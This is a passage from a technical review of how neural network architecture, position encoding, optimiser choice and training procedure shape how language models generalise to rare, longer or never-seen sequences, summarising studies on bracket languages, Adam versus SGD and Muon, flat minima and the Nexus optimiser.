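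Some checks support an effect of architecture. Mészáros and colleagues tried three learning rates and two optimisers. With each architecture at its best settings, the LSTM still did better on the languages with an even number of a's, and the Transformer did better on the others they tested. A larger Transformer did no better on the even-number languages, although all the networks were very small by current standards. The best evidence comes from the nested brackets. After ordinary prompts, the two architectures performed similarly. The LSTM matched square brackets 96% of the time and the Transformer 97%, with losses of 0.266 and 0.273. After impossible prompts, the LSTM matched them 54% of the time and the Transformer 98%, a gap of more than three standard errors.

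### Two bracket rules and 270 Transformers

Five seeds of one design give little idea of how much Transformers vary. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 Transformers with different depths, widths, training settings and seeds to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, while every invalid string failed both conditions. The test strings, such as ))((, had equal numbers but were wrongly nested, so they had zero probability in training. A network that accepts them follows a counting rule, and one that rejects them follows a nesting rule.

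All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the test strings, 66 of the 270 Transformers followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used only the first bracket, a rule that would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in training. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks relied on the first bracket early in training and later learned to suppress this rule only on ordinary strings.

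LSTMs were more consistent, with every one rejecting more than 60% of the test strings and so leaning towards nesting. This agrees with earlier findings that recurrent networks favour hierarchical rules, but in the middle-letter task Transformers gave the hierarchical answer more often than LSTMs did. An architecture's bias can evidently depend on the task and the training settings.

Among the Transformers, depth had a strong effect. Of the 66 networks that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of attention heads had no significant effect. Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting and those with two towards nesting. All 18 of the first-bracket networks had one layer and no weight decay. Changing only the initial weights or the order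 of the training data altered the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

Many of the networks that settled on nesting did so long after they had reached 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Accuracy on those strings alone doesn't explain why the rule changed so late. But the loss can keep falling after accuracy has levelled off, so the late change doesn't prove that the networks were moving between solutions that fit equally well.

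These networks classify finished strings rather than continue them. Li and colleagues also trained 79 Transformers to predict the next token in English questions. The training examples fit two rules for turning a statement into a question, which were to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. For "the dog that can bark has slept", the first rule moves "can" and the second moves "has". All 79 were perfect on ordinary sentences, but they again fell into two groups on sentences where the two rules gave different results.

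The starting weights can matter as much as the architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's initial weights until it can learn new tasks of a certain kind from very few examples. When networks had to learn a simple concept from five examples, average accuracy across architectures and input formats ranged from 64% to 73% with random initial weights and from 82% to 86% with meta-learned weights. All the architectures still did poorly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning, and the study did not test prompts that break a rule. Further training of a large model also starts from weights shaped by earlier training, so the differences between architectures in toy networks with random initial weights may shrink there.

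### Sequences longer than any in training

If training strings have at most 256 tokens, every longer string has zero training probability. A longer string can still follow all the rules of the language, so the natural right answer is to keep applying them. Researchers call this ability length generalisation.

How a Transformer continues an impossible prompt depends a lot on how it represents position. A plain average of tokens ignores their order, so most designs add information about each token's position. One method learns a separate vector for every position. A network trained on sequences of 256 tokens then has no trained vector for position 257. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that such an encoding is undefined outside the training range.

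Relative encodings use the distance between tokens, so "one token back" means the same at position 1,000 as at position 10. Rotary encoding (RoPE) does this by rotating the vectors that attention compares. If the vectors at positions i and j turn by angles iθ and jθ, the score for the pair depends on position only through (i − j)θ. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies a network that has to select a token purely by its position. The learned rule carried over to longer inputs with rotary encoding but worked only within the trained range with absolute encoding.

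Even a rule that carries over can weaken as the input gets longer, because attention is spread over more tokens. Suppose the correct token scores 5 higher than every other token. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the correct token has about 148 times the weight of any other. It receives 83% of the attention among 32 tokens but only 37% among 256.

Results with rotary encoding (RoPE) are mixed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* cites evidence that RoPE as usually implemented may impair length generalisation. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) derives a condition under which a single attention head will extend a positional rule exactly. The distance the head has to look back must be the same at nearly all positions, and the encoding must be able to give that distance the highest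 score. The paper also describes a task on which the head generalises to longer inputs without meeting this condition, because it can find the right token by its content.

### Which rules extend to longer inputs

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2023) tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts length generalisation in different architectures. The hierarchy ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Languages whose strings have an even number of a's are on the lowest level, aⁿbⁿ is one level up and aⁿbⁿcⁿ is higher still. The hierarchy is a poor guide to rule extrapolation in Transformers, which did worst on the lowest level in Mészáros and colleagues' experiments.

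Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L conjecture uses the program-length measure described earlier to predict that a Transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. For example, a string of any length with no repeated tokens can be copied by repeatedly finding the most recently copied token in the original and writing the token that follows it. If a token occurs twice, this method doesn't specify which occurrence to use. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites experiments in which Transformers learned to copy longer strings when no token repeated but failed when some did.

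Mészáros and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' result as proved, but later papers treat it as a conjecture that theory has only partly confirmed. Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed an idealised procedure that always selects the least complex Transformer that fits every input up to a given length. They proved that it generalises to longer inputs on a class of problems defined by C-RASP, a related programming language whose programs can pass information between positions only by counting. Like the Solomonoff-style account of impossible prompts, this result assumes that learning picks the simplest solution, which gradient training is not guaranteed to do.

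Altabaa and colleagues tested C-RASP and six other theories of what Transformers can do. They trained Transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. For each task they trained 135 networks, covering every combination of three network sizes, nine position encodings and five seeds. They counted a task as passed if any single network scored at least 90% at every length, after correction for guessing.

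Transformers learned to decide whether most of the bits in a string were ones, and this ability extended easily to 256 bits. Finding the last occurrence of a token and reading off what followed it worked in 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding. Only one of the 135 networks could handle brackets of one kind nested to any depth, a task that a short counting program can solve. That network had no position encoding. No network could handle two kinds of bracket, and the networks failed at parity even at the trained lengths.

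No position encoding was best for every task. Relative encodings worked for finding a token by its content, but a fixed absolute encoding built from sine waves worked for looking up an item by its number in a list. The second result conflicts with the simple rule that only relative encodings generalise. A sine-wave encoding is at least defined at every position, unlike learned position vectors.

C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes on longer inputs, more than any other theory. It wrongly predicted that Transformers would fail to find the last occurrence of a token, because it has no means of retrieving a token by its content. Its correct predictions can also hold for reasons other than the one the theory gives. C-RASP can't express parity, but the networks couldn't fit even the short training examples, which suggests that training failed before any limit on what they could express mattered.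 With brackets of one kind, a solution exists and C-RASP can express it, but the networks almost never learned it.

Small Transformers are also a poor guide to large ones. Altabaa and colleagues gave the same tasks to five pretrained language models. Each prompt described the task in words and included three solved examples, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. On inputs of 128 items, none could reliably identify the majority bit or look up an item by its number, although small Transformers trained on these tasks learned both. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length.

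*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) proposes that when an input is longer than any in a model's training data for one task, the model can use skills learned from related tasks. A model trained on the web has learned many related tasks, unlike a small network trained on a single toy language. The web-trained model's behaviour on a long input might therefore depend on whether its training text included a similar task at that length, as well as on its position encoding.

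## How optimisers learn rare tokens and weak patterns

The optimiser, like the architecture, affects how quickly a network learns each pattern in its training text, and the common optimisers differ most on rare or weak patterns. These differences may also affect how the network handles improbable sequences, because it can only handle them using what it learned from other text.

### Three ways to use a gradient

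Let g be the gradient of the loss for a single weight w, and let η be the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. Gradient descent changes the weight by the rule

w ← w − η g.

SGD applies this rule to a gradient estimated from a batch, a small sample of the training data. It usually adds momentum, which means following a running average of recent gradients.

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

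m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / √v

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. The full rule also corrects for both averages starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays constant for a long time, m/√v is 1 whether the gradient is 0.5 or 0.0005. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *The Rich and the Simple* that setting β₁ and β₂ to zero turns Adam into sign descent, which moves every weight by η, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Theorists often study sign descent instead of Adam because it is easier to analyse.

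Muon works on a whole matrix of weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a certain strength, and these strengths are the matrix's singular values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, give the rule as follows. Muon accumulates recent gradients in a matrix B, factors it as B = U S Vᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and makes the update

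W ← W − η U Vᵀ.

The matrix U Vᵀ is B with every non-zero singular value set to one. Muon approximates it with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers usually use Adam for a language model's embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and its output head (which turns the last activations into a score for each token).

### Why rare words are slow

Suppose a common word makes up one token in 10 and a rare word makes up one in 10,000. Each word has a single weight that starts one unit from its best value, and its loss is half the squared distance from that value, multiplied by the word's frequency. The initial gradients are 0.1 and 0.0001, so gradient descent at first moves the rare word's weight 1,000 times more slowly. With a learning rate of 1, the distance halves in about 7 steps for the common word and about 6,900 for the rare one.

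Raising the learning rate doesn't remove the difference. At η = 10, the frequent word's weight reaches its best value in one step, but the rare word's weight still takes about 690 steps to halve its distance from its own best value. Above η = 20, the frequent word's weight overshoots by more at every step. Sign descent with η = 0.01 brings both weights to their best values in 100 steps, though with a fixed step size they can then oscillate around those values.

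*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem of this kind to explain why Adam trains language models so much faster than SGD. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of all text. Tokens outside the top thousand would each be rarer than one in 11,000, but together they would make up about a third of the text, so an optimiser that learns rare tokens slowly would be slow on much of it.

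Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

Researchers tested whether uneven class frequencies make SGD fall behind Adam by introducing them into a task where SGD normally does well. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying images and drawing a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, whereas Adam learned both halves. These runs used the whole dataset at every step, so the result wasn't due to batches missing the rare classes. The same gap appeared in a linear model with random inputs, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss could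 speed SGD up.

Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of the result for infinitely small steps, in a simplified problem where each class has its own single input. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class with frequency π shrinks in proportion to 1/(πt), where t is the training time. The rare word in the example takes until time 10,000 to reach the loss that the frequent word reaches at time 10. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. They acknowledge that this problem favours sign descent, because each input lies along a single coordinate axis.

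Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how the gap between gradient descent and sign descent grows with vocabulary size in a linear model that predicts each word from the one before it. To reach a small error, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while for sign descent the number grows with the square root of vocabulary size. Their predictions came close to the results on real web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Sign descent scales better only when word frequencies fall off no faster than Zipf's law; otherwise it scales worse.

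### Batch size changes the comparison

SGD can match Adam on ordinary text when batches are small. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained language models with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning both optimisers carefully. With 1,024 sequences in each batch, SGD did worse than Adam on tokens of every frequency, and the gap was largest on the rarest. With 64 sequences, SGD performed about as well as Adam and the gap was no larger on rare tokens, although token frequencies were the same in both cases. A model with a billion parameters did slightly better with SGD than with Adam at a batch size of 16.

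One reason is that, with a fixed amount of text, a batch 16 times smaller allows 16 times as many steps. Another is that small batches give noisy gradients, and noise weakens the effect of taking signs. Suppose two weights have true gradients of 0.01 and 0.001, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The first estimate has the right sign 50.4% of the time and the second 50.04%. On average, sign descent then moves the first weight by 0.008η per step and the second by 0.0008η, so the first moves ten times as fast, matching the ratio of the gradients. Larger batches reduce the noise and bring the two speeds closer together. In a real network the noise differs from weight to weight, so small batches may only partly restore the original ratio.

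Uneven token frequencies also can't fully explain Adam's advantage over SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer on the human genome with a vocabulary of five tokens, all nearly equally frequent except the one for unknown letters. SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. Conversely, on a set of photographs with very uneven classes, a more modern network and training procedure shrank the difference between the optimisers by about 93%.

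Another of their experiments supports Kunstner and colleagues' account. In a language model with 50 million parameters, using Adam for the output head and SGD for everything else closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. The output head has a separate row of weights for each token, so SGD's difficulty with rare tokens should be greatest there.

### Muon and rare facts

Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, but a network usually spreads a fact over many weights. Wang and colleagues model the storage of facts with a single matrix that turns a vector for a question, such as where the United Nations headquarters is, into a vector for the answer. The matrix can hold many facts as a sum of parts, one for each fact. The gradient is roughly a sum of the same parts, each multiplied by how often its fact occurs in training. If the vectors for different facts are at right angles, the gradient's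 singular values reflect these frequencies.

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the difference between the optimisers. Let one fact have frequency 0.1 and use the vector (1, 1)/√2 for both question and answer, and let the other have frequency 0.0001 and use (1, −1)/√2. Leaving out the corrections from competing answers, the direction that improves the loss is

| | |
|---|---|
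| 0.05005 | 0.04995 |
| 0.04995 | 0.05005 |

All four entries are positive, so sign descent increases all four weights equally. This strengthens only the frequent fact, and the rare one doesn't start to strengthen until the frequent one is nearly learned. Muon sets both singular values, 0.1 and 0.0001, to one, so its update has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which strengthens both facts equally. If the facts had used the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, sign descent would also have strengthened them equally.

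Wang and colleagues prove a general version for many facts with two levels of frequency. When the predicted probability of the best-learned fact is nearly 1, Muon has learned the worst-learned fact almost as well, for any set of vectors at right angles to one another. Gradient descent has learned the worst-learned fact much less well than the best, and sign descent can give either result, depending on the vectors. The proof assumes the right angles, but in Llama 3 8B the average angles between the vectors for 3,000 facts were close to 90 degrees.

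To measure where Muon helps in a real Transformer, they then trained models with 160 million parameters on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to read, while the value and output matrices determine what information to pass on. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Earlier research suggests that models store facts mainly in the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

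| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All of these | 3.565 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the matrices thought to store facts. Their singular values were also more even with Muon than with Adam, and this held across ten random seeds.

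To test directly how optimisers learn rare facts, Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size to answer questions about more than 200,000 people from synthetic biographies. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest, SGD did badly, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam.

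This is good evidence that Muon learns rare facts sooner, but it doesn't show that a Muon-trained model would still know more of them once an Adam-trained model had caught up in overall loss. To separate these effects, we need to compare optimisers at equal loss. A comparison of six optimisers, discussed later, found that they all had the same relative losses on different tokens. The facts in this test also appeared in the training data, though rarely, so each contributed to the gradient.

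### Strong and weak patterns

A pattern that appears in every training example can still be weak if another feature that also predicts the answer is more noticeable. Most of the evidence on such patterns comes from images and toy data.

Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, an upper and a lower. Horizontal position separates the classes almost perfectly, but the best boundary is curved and uses vertical position too. A network trained with gradient descent used only horizontal position, while networks trained with Adam used both. The researchers proved that gradient descent and sign descent differ in the same way in a simplified version of the problem. In one typical run, Adam's accuracy on new points was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

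The difference between SGD and Adam was larger when the easy feature became misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch on every zero and a green patch on every one and two. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with SGD was right 66.6% of the time, and the one trained with Adam was right 86% of the time. Adam also did better on the hardest groups in two sets of photographs and two sets of text. In one of the text tasks, the network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words were a common but unreliable clue. Both text tasks involved classifying text, not generating it.

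Muon also seems to pick up the weaker feature early. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) describes training on digits that had their usual colour 99% of the time. Accuracy on the unusually coloured digits improved early with Muon, but much later with a sign-based optimiser and with gradient descent with normalised step sizes.

A network with two layers and no non-linear steps shows why the order of learning differs. It has to learn several patterns, each with a target strength λ, and θ is the strength it has learned so far. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the following equations for the growth of θ:

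Gradient descent: dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

Muon without momentum or noise: dθ/dt = √θ while θ is below λ

Under gradient descent, a stronger pattern grows faster from the start, and its lead compounds. If two patterns have target strengths of 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong one reaches half its target at time 2.1 and the weak one at time 6.9. Under the simplified Muon, both grow at the same speed, so the weak one reaches half its target first, at time 1.4 compared with 2.8 for the strong one.

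### When learning patterns together hurts

Learning one pattern at a time can be an advantage. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained image networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position also identified the digit, then tested them without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it relied on the digit's shape for longer before it began to use the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature, and Muon did better. Which optimiser works better therefore depends on whether the stronger feature remains reliable in the test.

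Learning patterns separately can also keep a network from finding what they have in common. In another toy task, a linear network had to learn one simple mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also got the unseen combinations right, while the Muon network had memorised each training combination separately.

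Dragutinović and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to the question of impossible prompts. They trained a two-layer Transformer to continue sequences that move around a circle of the numbers 1 to 8 in equal steps. The training steps were +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, so a sequence with step −2, such as 8, 6, 4, 2, 8, never occurred. A network could learn the general rule of repeating the last difference, or learn each step size separately. When trained with SGD, the Transformer predicted the unseen sequences almost as well as those with step +2, but when trained with Muon it predicted them badly. These sequences have a natural right answer because they follow the general rule, whereas abaa breaks a rule of its language.

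Dragutinović and colleagues say their work leaves open how Muon behaves at large scale. Jacobs and Burkholz show that small batches can make Muon learn stronger patterns first, because noise blurs the resetting of singular values to one, just as it weakens the effect of taking signs. In an image Transformer, they found that the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices (roughly, the number of directions it uses significantly) rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.3% to 0.6%, so there is little sign yet that this effect is important in language models.

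### Sequences that produce no gradient

All these differences depend on the training data providing some gradient, however small. A sequence that never occurs provides none, and no update rule can replace it. Gradient descent multiplies a zero gradient by the learning rate, Adam adds nothing to its running averages, and Muon rescales only the nonzero singular values. The input embedding of a token that never occurs also gets no gradient.

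The optimiser can therefore affect what a model does after abaa only through features learned from other strings, such as aabb. One feature might compare the number of a's with the number of b's, and another might detect that a b has appeared. An optimiser that strengthened the counting feature could make the model more likely to add two b's, but the update rule doesn't determine how that feature will respond to letters in an order that never occurred in training. No optimiser was consistently better in the toy experiments. Adam did better on ones and twos with a red patch, a combination that never occurred in training, while SGD did better than Muon on the unseen steps around the circle.

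## Training runs with equal loss and different behaviour

Some researchers have compared models with the same pretraining loss, so that overall skill at prediction can't explain how they differ.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, made early comparisons of this kind and introduced the term "saturation regime". They trained on text from artificial sources, such as a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They used masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so the results apply to next-token models only by analogy.

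Three methods produced models of nearly equal loss: continuing to train a model after its loss had levelled off, training larger models, and adding a training objective designed to make the model's internal representations less useful. Each model's weights were then frozen, and a simple classifier was trained on its representations. For the grammar, the classifier had to identify symbols in the tree structure behind a sentence.

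| Source of the representations | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. For the last row, Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the exact probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of a trained network's representations. These probabilities are perfect predictions, but the classifier did worse with them than with either network's representations. A network can therefore store information about the grammar in a more usable form than its predictions provide.

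The other two methods also produced differences. At the same loss, larger models raised the classifier's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar and 2.0 points on text sampled from a small language model. Training for longer after the loss had levelled off raised it by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on another artificial source.

These differences are in the models' weights and representations, and appear only when someone trains a new classifier. They are a form of the parameter non-identifiability described earlier. The tests on the grammar also used sentences from the same distribution as the training text, and Liu and colleagues left out-of-distribution behaviour to future work.

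Next-token models can also behave differently at equal loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Models with lower loss tended to perform better on later tasks. But in three of the five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three groups a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse.

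### A small Transformer inside a larger one

Larger models might seem to do better simply because they can represent more. But a large enough Transformer can also compute exactly the same function as a smaller one, as Liu and colleagues show in the version they published in 2023. To double a network's width, store every internal vector h twice and replace each weight matrix W with

| | |
|---|---|
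| W/2 | W/2 |
| W/2 | W/2 |

Each half of the result is then Wh/2 + Wh/2 = Wh, as before. Adding layers is even easier because each Transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing.

The larger network could therefore have ended up as a copy of the smaller one, with the same loss and the same less useful representations. Training instead gave it more useful representations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the implicit bias of the training algorithm. But this better solution may exist only in the larger network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training algorithm.

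### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation s to every weight raises the loss by about s²/2 times the trace. On the grammar, the trace was 8.0 after ordinary training and 19.3 after training with the harmful objective. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 would therefore raise the two losses by about 0.0004 and 0.0010 nats.

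SGD tends to drift towards flatter minima. Even a perfect model can't predict every next token with certainty, so the gradient from any one batch is rarely zero, and the weights keep moving slightly around the minimum. At the minimum, the covariance of this gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that this noise gradually moves the weights along the set of minima towards points where the Hessian has a lower trace. The drift is slow, and when the learning rate is small, halving it quadruples the number of steps needed. The proof covers SGD but not Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

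The 2023 version includes tests on real text. Liu and colleagues trained a masked model with 330 million parameters on novels, with and without weight decay and dropout. The validation loss was 1.85 in both cases. Without them, the trace was about 40% higher, and accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another fell from 62.9% to 60.2%. Adding an algorithm that searches for flat regions brought accuracy back to 62.5%, although the loss rose to 1.89. This supports the explanation, but the differences in accuracy are small and have no error bars.

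Their proof about a toy bracket language comes closest to addressing impossible sequences. Every training string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network has to fill in one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting brackets or by memorising strings with random features, and the counting solution is flatter. Suppose someone freezes the features of the flattest solution and trains a new output layer on n random bracket strings to report the difference between the two counts. With probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ (99.9% for ten strings), the network will then give the correct difference for all such strings, including unbalanced ones that could not occur in the original training data.

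Most of these random strings are far too unbalanced to occur in training, so the flattest solution has learned something that remains useful outside the training distribution. But the proof applies to a very simple network whose output layer is trained on examples of random strings. It doesn't show what the original network would do with such a string.

Flatness also can't determine behaviour by itself. The single unit described earlier computes the same function whether its weights are equal or very unequal, but its minimum is about fifty times sharper when they are very unequal. Liu and colleagues reply that ordinary training seldom produces such unequal weights. If so, flatness may still be a useful sign of what a network has learned.

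### Bringing the minima of different sources together

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as websites, code and mathematics, and each source has its own minimum, the weights that give the lowest loss on it. Training minimises the average loss over all sources. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers how close the final weights are to these separate minima. This distance can differ between models with the same average loss.

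A simple model shows why this might matter. Suppose that the loss on each source is c + (a/2)d², where d is the distance from that source's minimum, and that the minima are scattered around a common centre with variance σ². Training on K sources puts the weights at the average of their K minima. The expected losses are

training sources: c + (a/2)(1 − 1/K)σ²

a new source: c + (a/2)(1 + 1/K)σ²

The new source has the higher loss because its minimum was not included in the average. The gap is aσ²/K, so it is smaller when the minima are closer together. For example, let a = 1 and K = 10. A region with c = 1.00 and σ² = 1 has a training loss of 1.45 and a loss of 1.55 on a new source. A region with c = 1.36 and σ² = 0.2 has the same training loss but a loss of 1.47 on a new source.

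This argument assumes that the new source comes from the same distribution as the training sources. The benefit also shrinks as the number of sources grows, and Chen and colleagues note that pretraining often uses more than 50.

### The inner and outer loops

Finding every source's minimum during training would take far too much computation. The Nexus optimiser instead encourages the gradients of different sources to point in similar directions. Standard training often measures gradients on several small batches at the same weights, adds them up and makes one update. Nexus changes this procedure as follows:

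1. Copy the model.
2. In the inner loop, take the small batches in turn. For each one, measure the gradient at the copy's current weights and move the copy a fixed distance against it.
3. In the outer loop, pass the copy's total movement to an ordinary optimiser, such as AdamW, in place of the gradient, and update the main model.
4. Reset the copy to the main model's new weights and repeat.

Each gradient after the first now depends on the steps already taken for other batches. To see the effect, take two batches with losses L₁ and L₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂, and let each step be γ times the gradient. Averaged over both possible orders, the copy moves approximately as if it were descending

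L₁ + L₂ − (γ/2) g₁ · g₂.

The last term rewards steps that align the gradients. It would also reward steps that make the gradients larger, and training slowed badly when Chen and colleagues tried this version. With steps of fixed length, only the angle between the gradients matters. The method doesn't need source labels for the batches, because neighbouring batches usually come from different sources. It also adds almost no computation.

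### What Nexus changed

Chen and colleagues trained models from 130 million to 3 billion parameters with AdamW alone and with Nexus added. These are their results for the largest model:

| Measure | AdamW | With Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Out-of-distribution loss | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 44% | 59% |
| MATH500 (harder maths problems) | 32% | 40% |
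| HumanEval (programming) | 43% | 47% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The out-of-distribution loss is measured on a private collection of text, where lower loss tends to go with better benchmark results. The average gain grew with model size, from 0.8 percentage points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest. When Chen and colleagues trained the largest model on twice as much text, the average gain was 3.7 points. The Nexus model solved more than 95% of the GSM8K problems that the AdamW model solved, so it mostly added new correct answers.

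The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared under a different learning-rate schedule, with the Nexus model scoring 59% and the AdamW model 60%. Nexus still raised the average over all benchmarks from 41.0% to 43.4%. Under both schedules, Nexus lowered the average loss on the benchmark texts by about 0.03 nats, which is better evidence of a real effect than any single score.

It is less clear that closer minima caused the improvement. Nexus reduced the average distance from the final weights to the minima by less than 1% for the pretraining data and by about 3% for GSM8K. GSM8K had the largest gain, but its gradients agreed slightly less with the training gradients under Nexus than under AdamW.

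The two pretraining losses, which differed by 0.004 nats, may also be too far apart to treat as equal. Mathematics made up 10% of the training mixture, so a model that was 0.03 nats better on mathematics and no different elsewhere would have an average loss only 0.003 nats lower. The models could therefore have nearly the same average loss and still differ noticeably on a common kind of text.

The results of changing the data mixture are consistent with this. When mathematics made up 70% of the training data, Nexus no longer helped on GSM8K, but its gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 1.1 points to 5.8. With this mixture, its out-of-distribution loss was 0.010 nats higher than AdamW's. Chen and colleagues compare Nexus to automatically adjusting the data mixture to favour sources with little data or difficult material. On this reading, Nexus improves some parts of the training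 distribution while slightly worsening others, which is possible only above the minimum loss.

Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 nats compared with AdamW and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. But the two optimisers had almost the same benchmark loss at equal pretraining loss (a comparison known as loss-to-loss scaling), so Muon's advantage on benchmarks seems to come from its lower pretraining loss. Nexus doesn't yet work well with Muon, and the combination did worse on benchmarks than Nexus with AdamW.

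### Paths between AdamW and Muon solutions

AdamW and Muon can reach different solutions even if they perform alike on benchmarks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) constructs a tiny problem in which the two optimisers favour different functions, both of which fit the training data perfectly. According to the underlying theory, if training converges, AdamW with weight decay keeps the largest single weight below a limit, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

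In one sixteen-input case allowed by Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the AdamW solution outputs |x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆| and the Muon solution outputs 2|x₁|. Muon's single coefficient of 2 is larger than any of AdamW's, which are all 1, but the Euclidean norm of its coefficients is smaller, at 2 instead of 4. Both networks output exactly 1 on every training example. If x₂ is 1 and all other inputs are 0, the AdamW network outputs 1 and the Muon network outputs 0. Adding more data drawn from the same training examples would not remove this difference. Zhang and colleagues chose the data and the strength of weight decay to produce it, so it shows only that such a difference is possible.

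Zhang and colleagues also studied small GPT-2-style language models trained with each optimiser. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor model, partly because units that do the same job are in different positions. They therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other, then joined the two networks by a path with one bend, training the weights at the bend to give a low loss.

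The loss barrier at a point on this path is the loss there minus a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. In one example, the AdamW model had a loss of 3.51 and the Muon model 3.48. The highest recorded loss on the path was 3.55, about 0.06 above the weighted average. On datasets not used in training, the loss was below the weighted average in nearly all cases, such as when a path trained on Wikipedia text was tested on stories.

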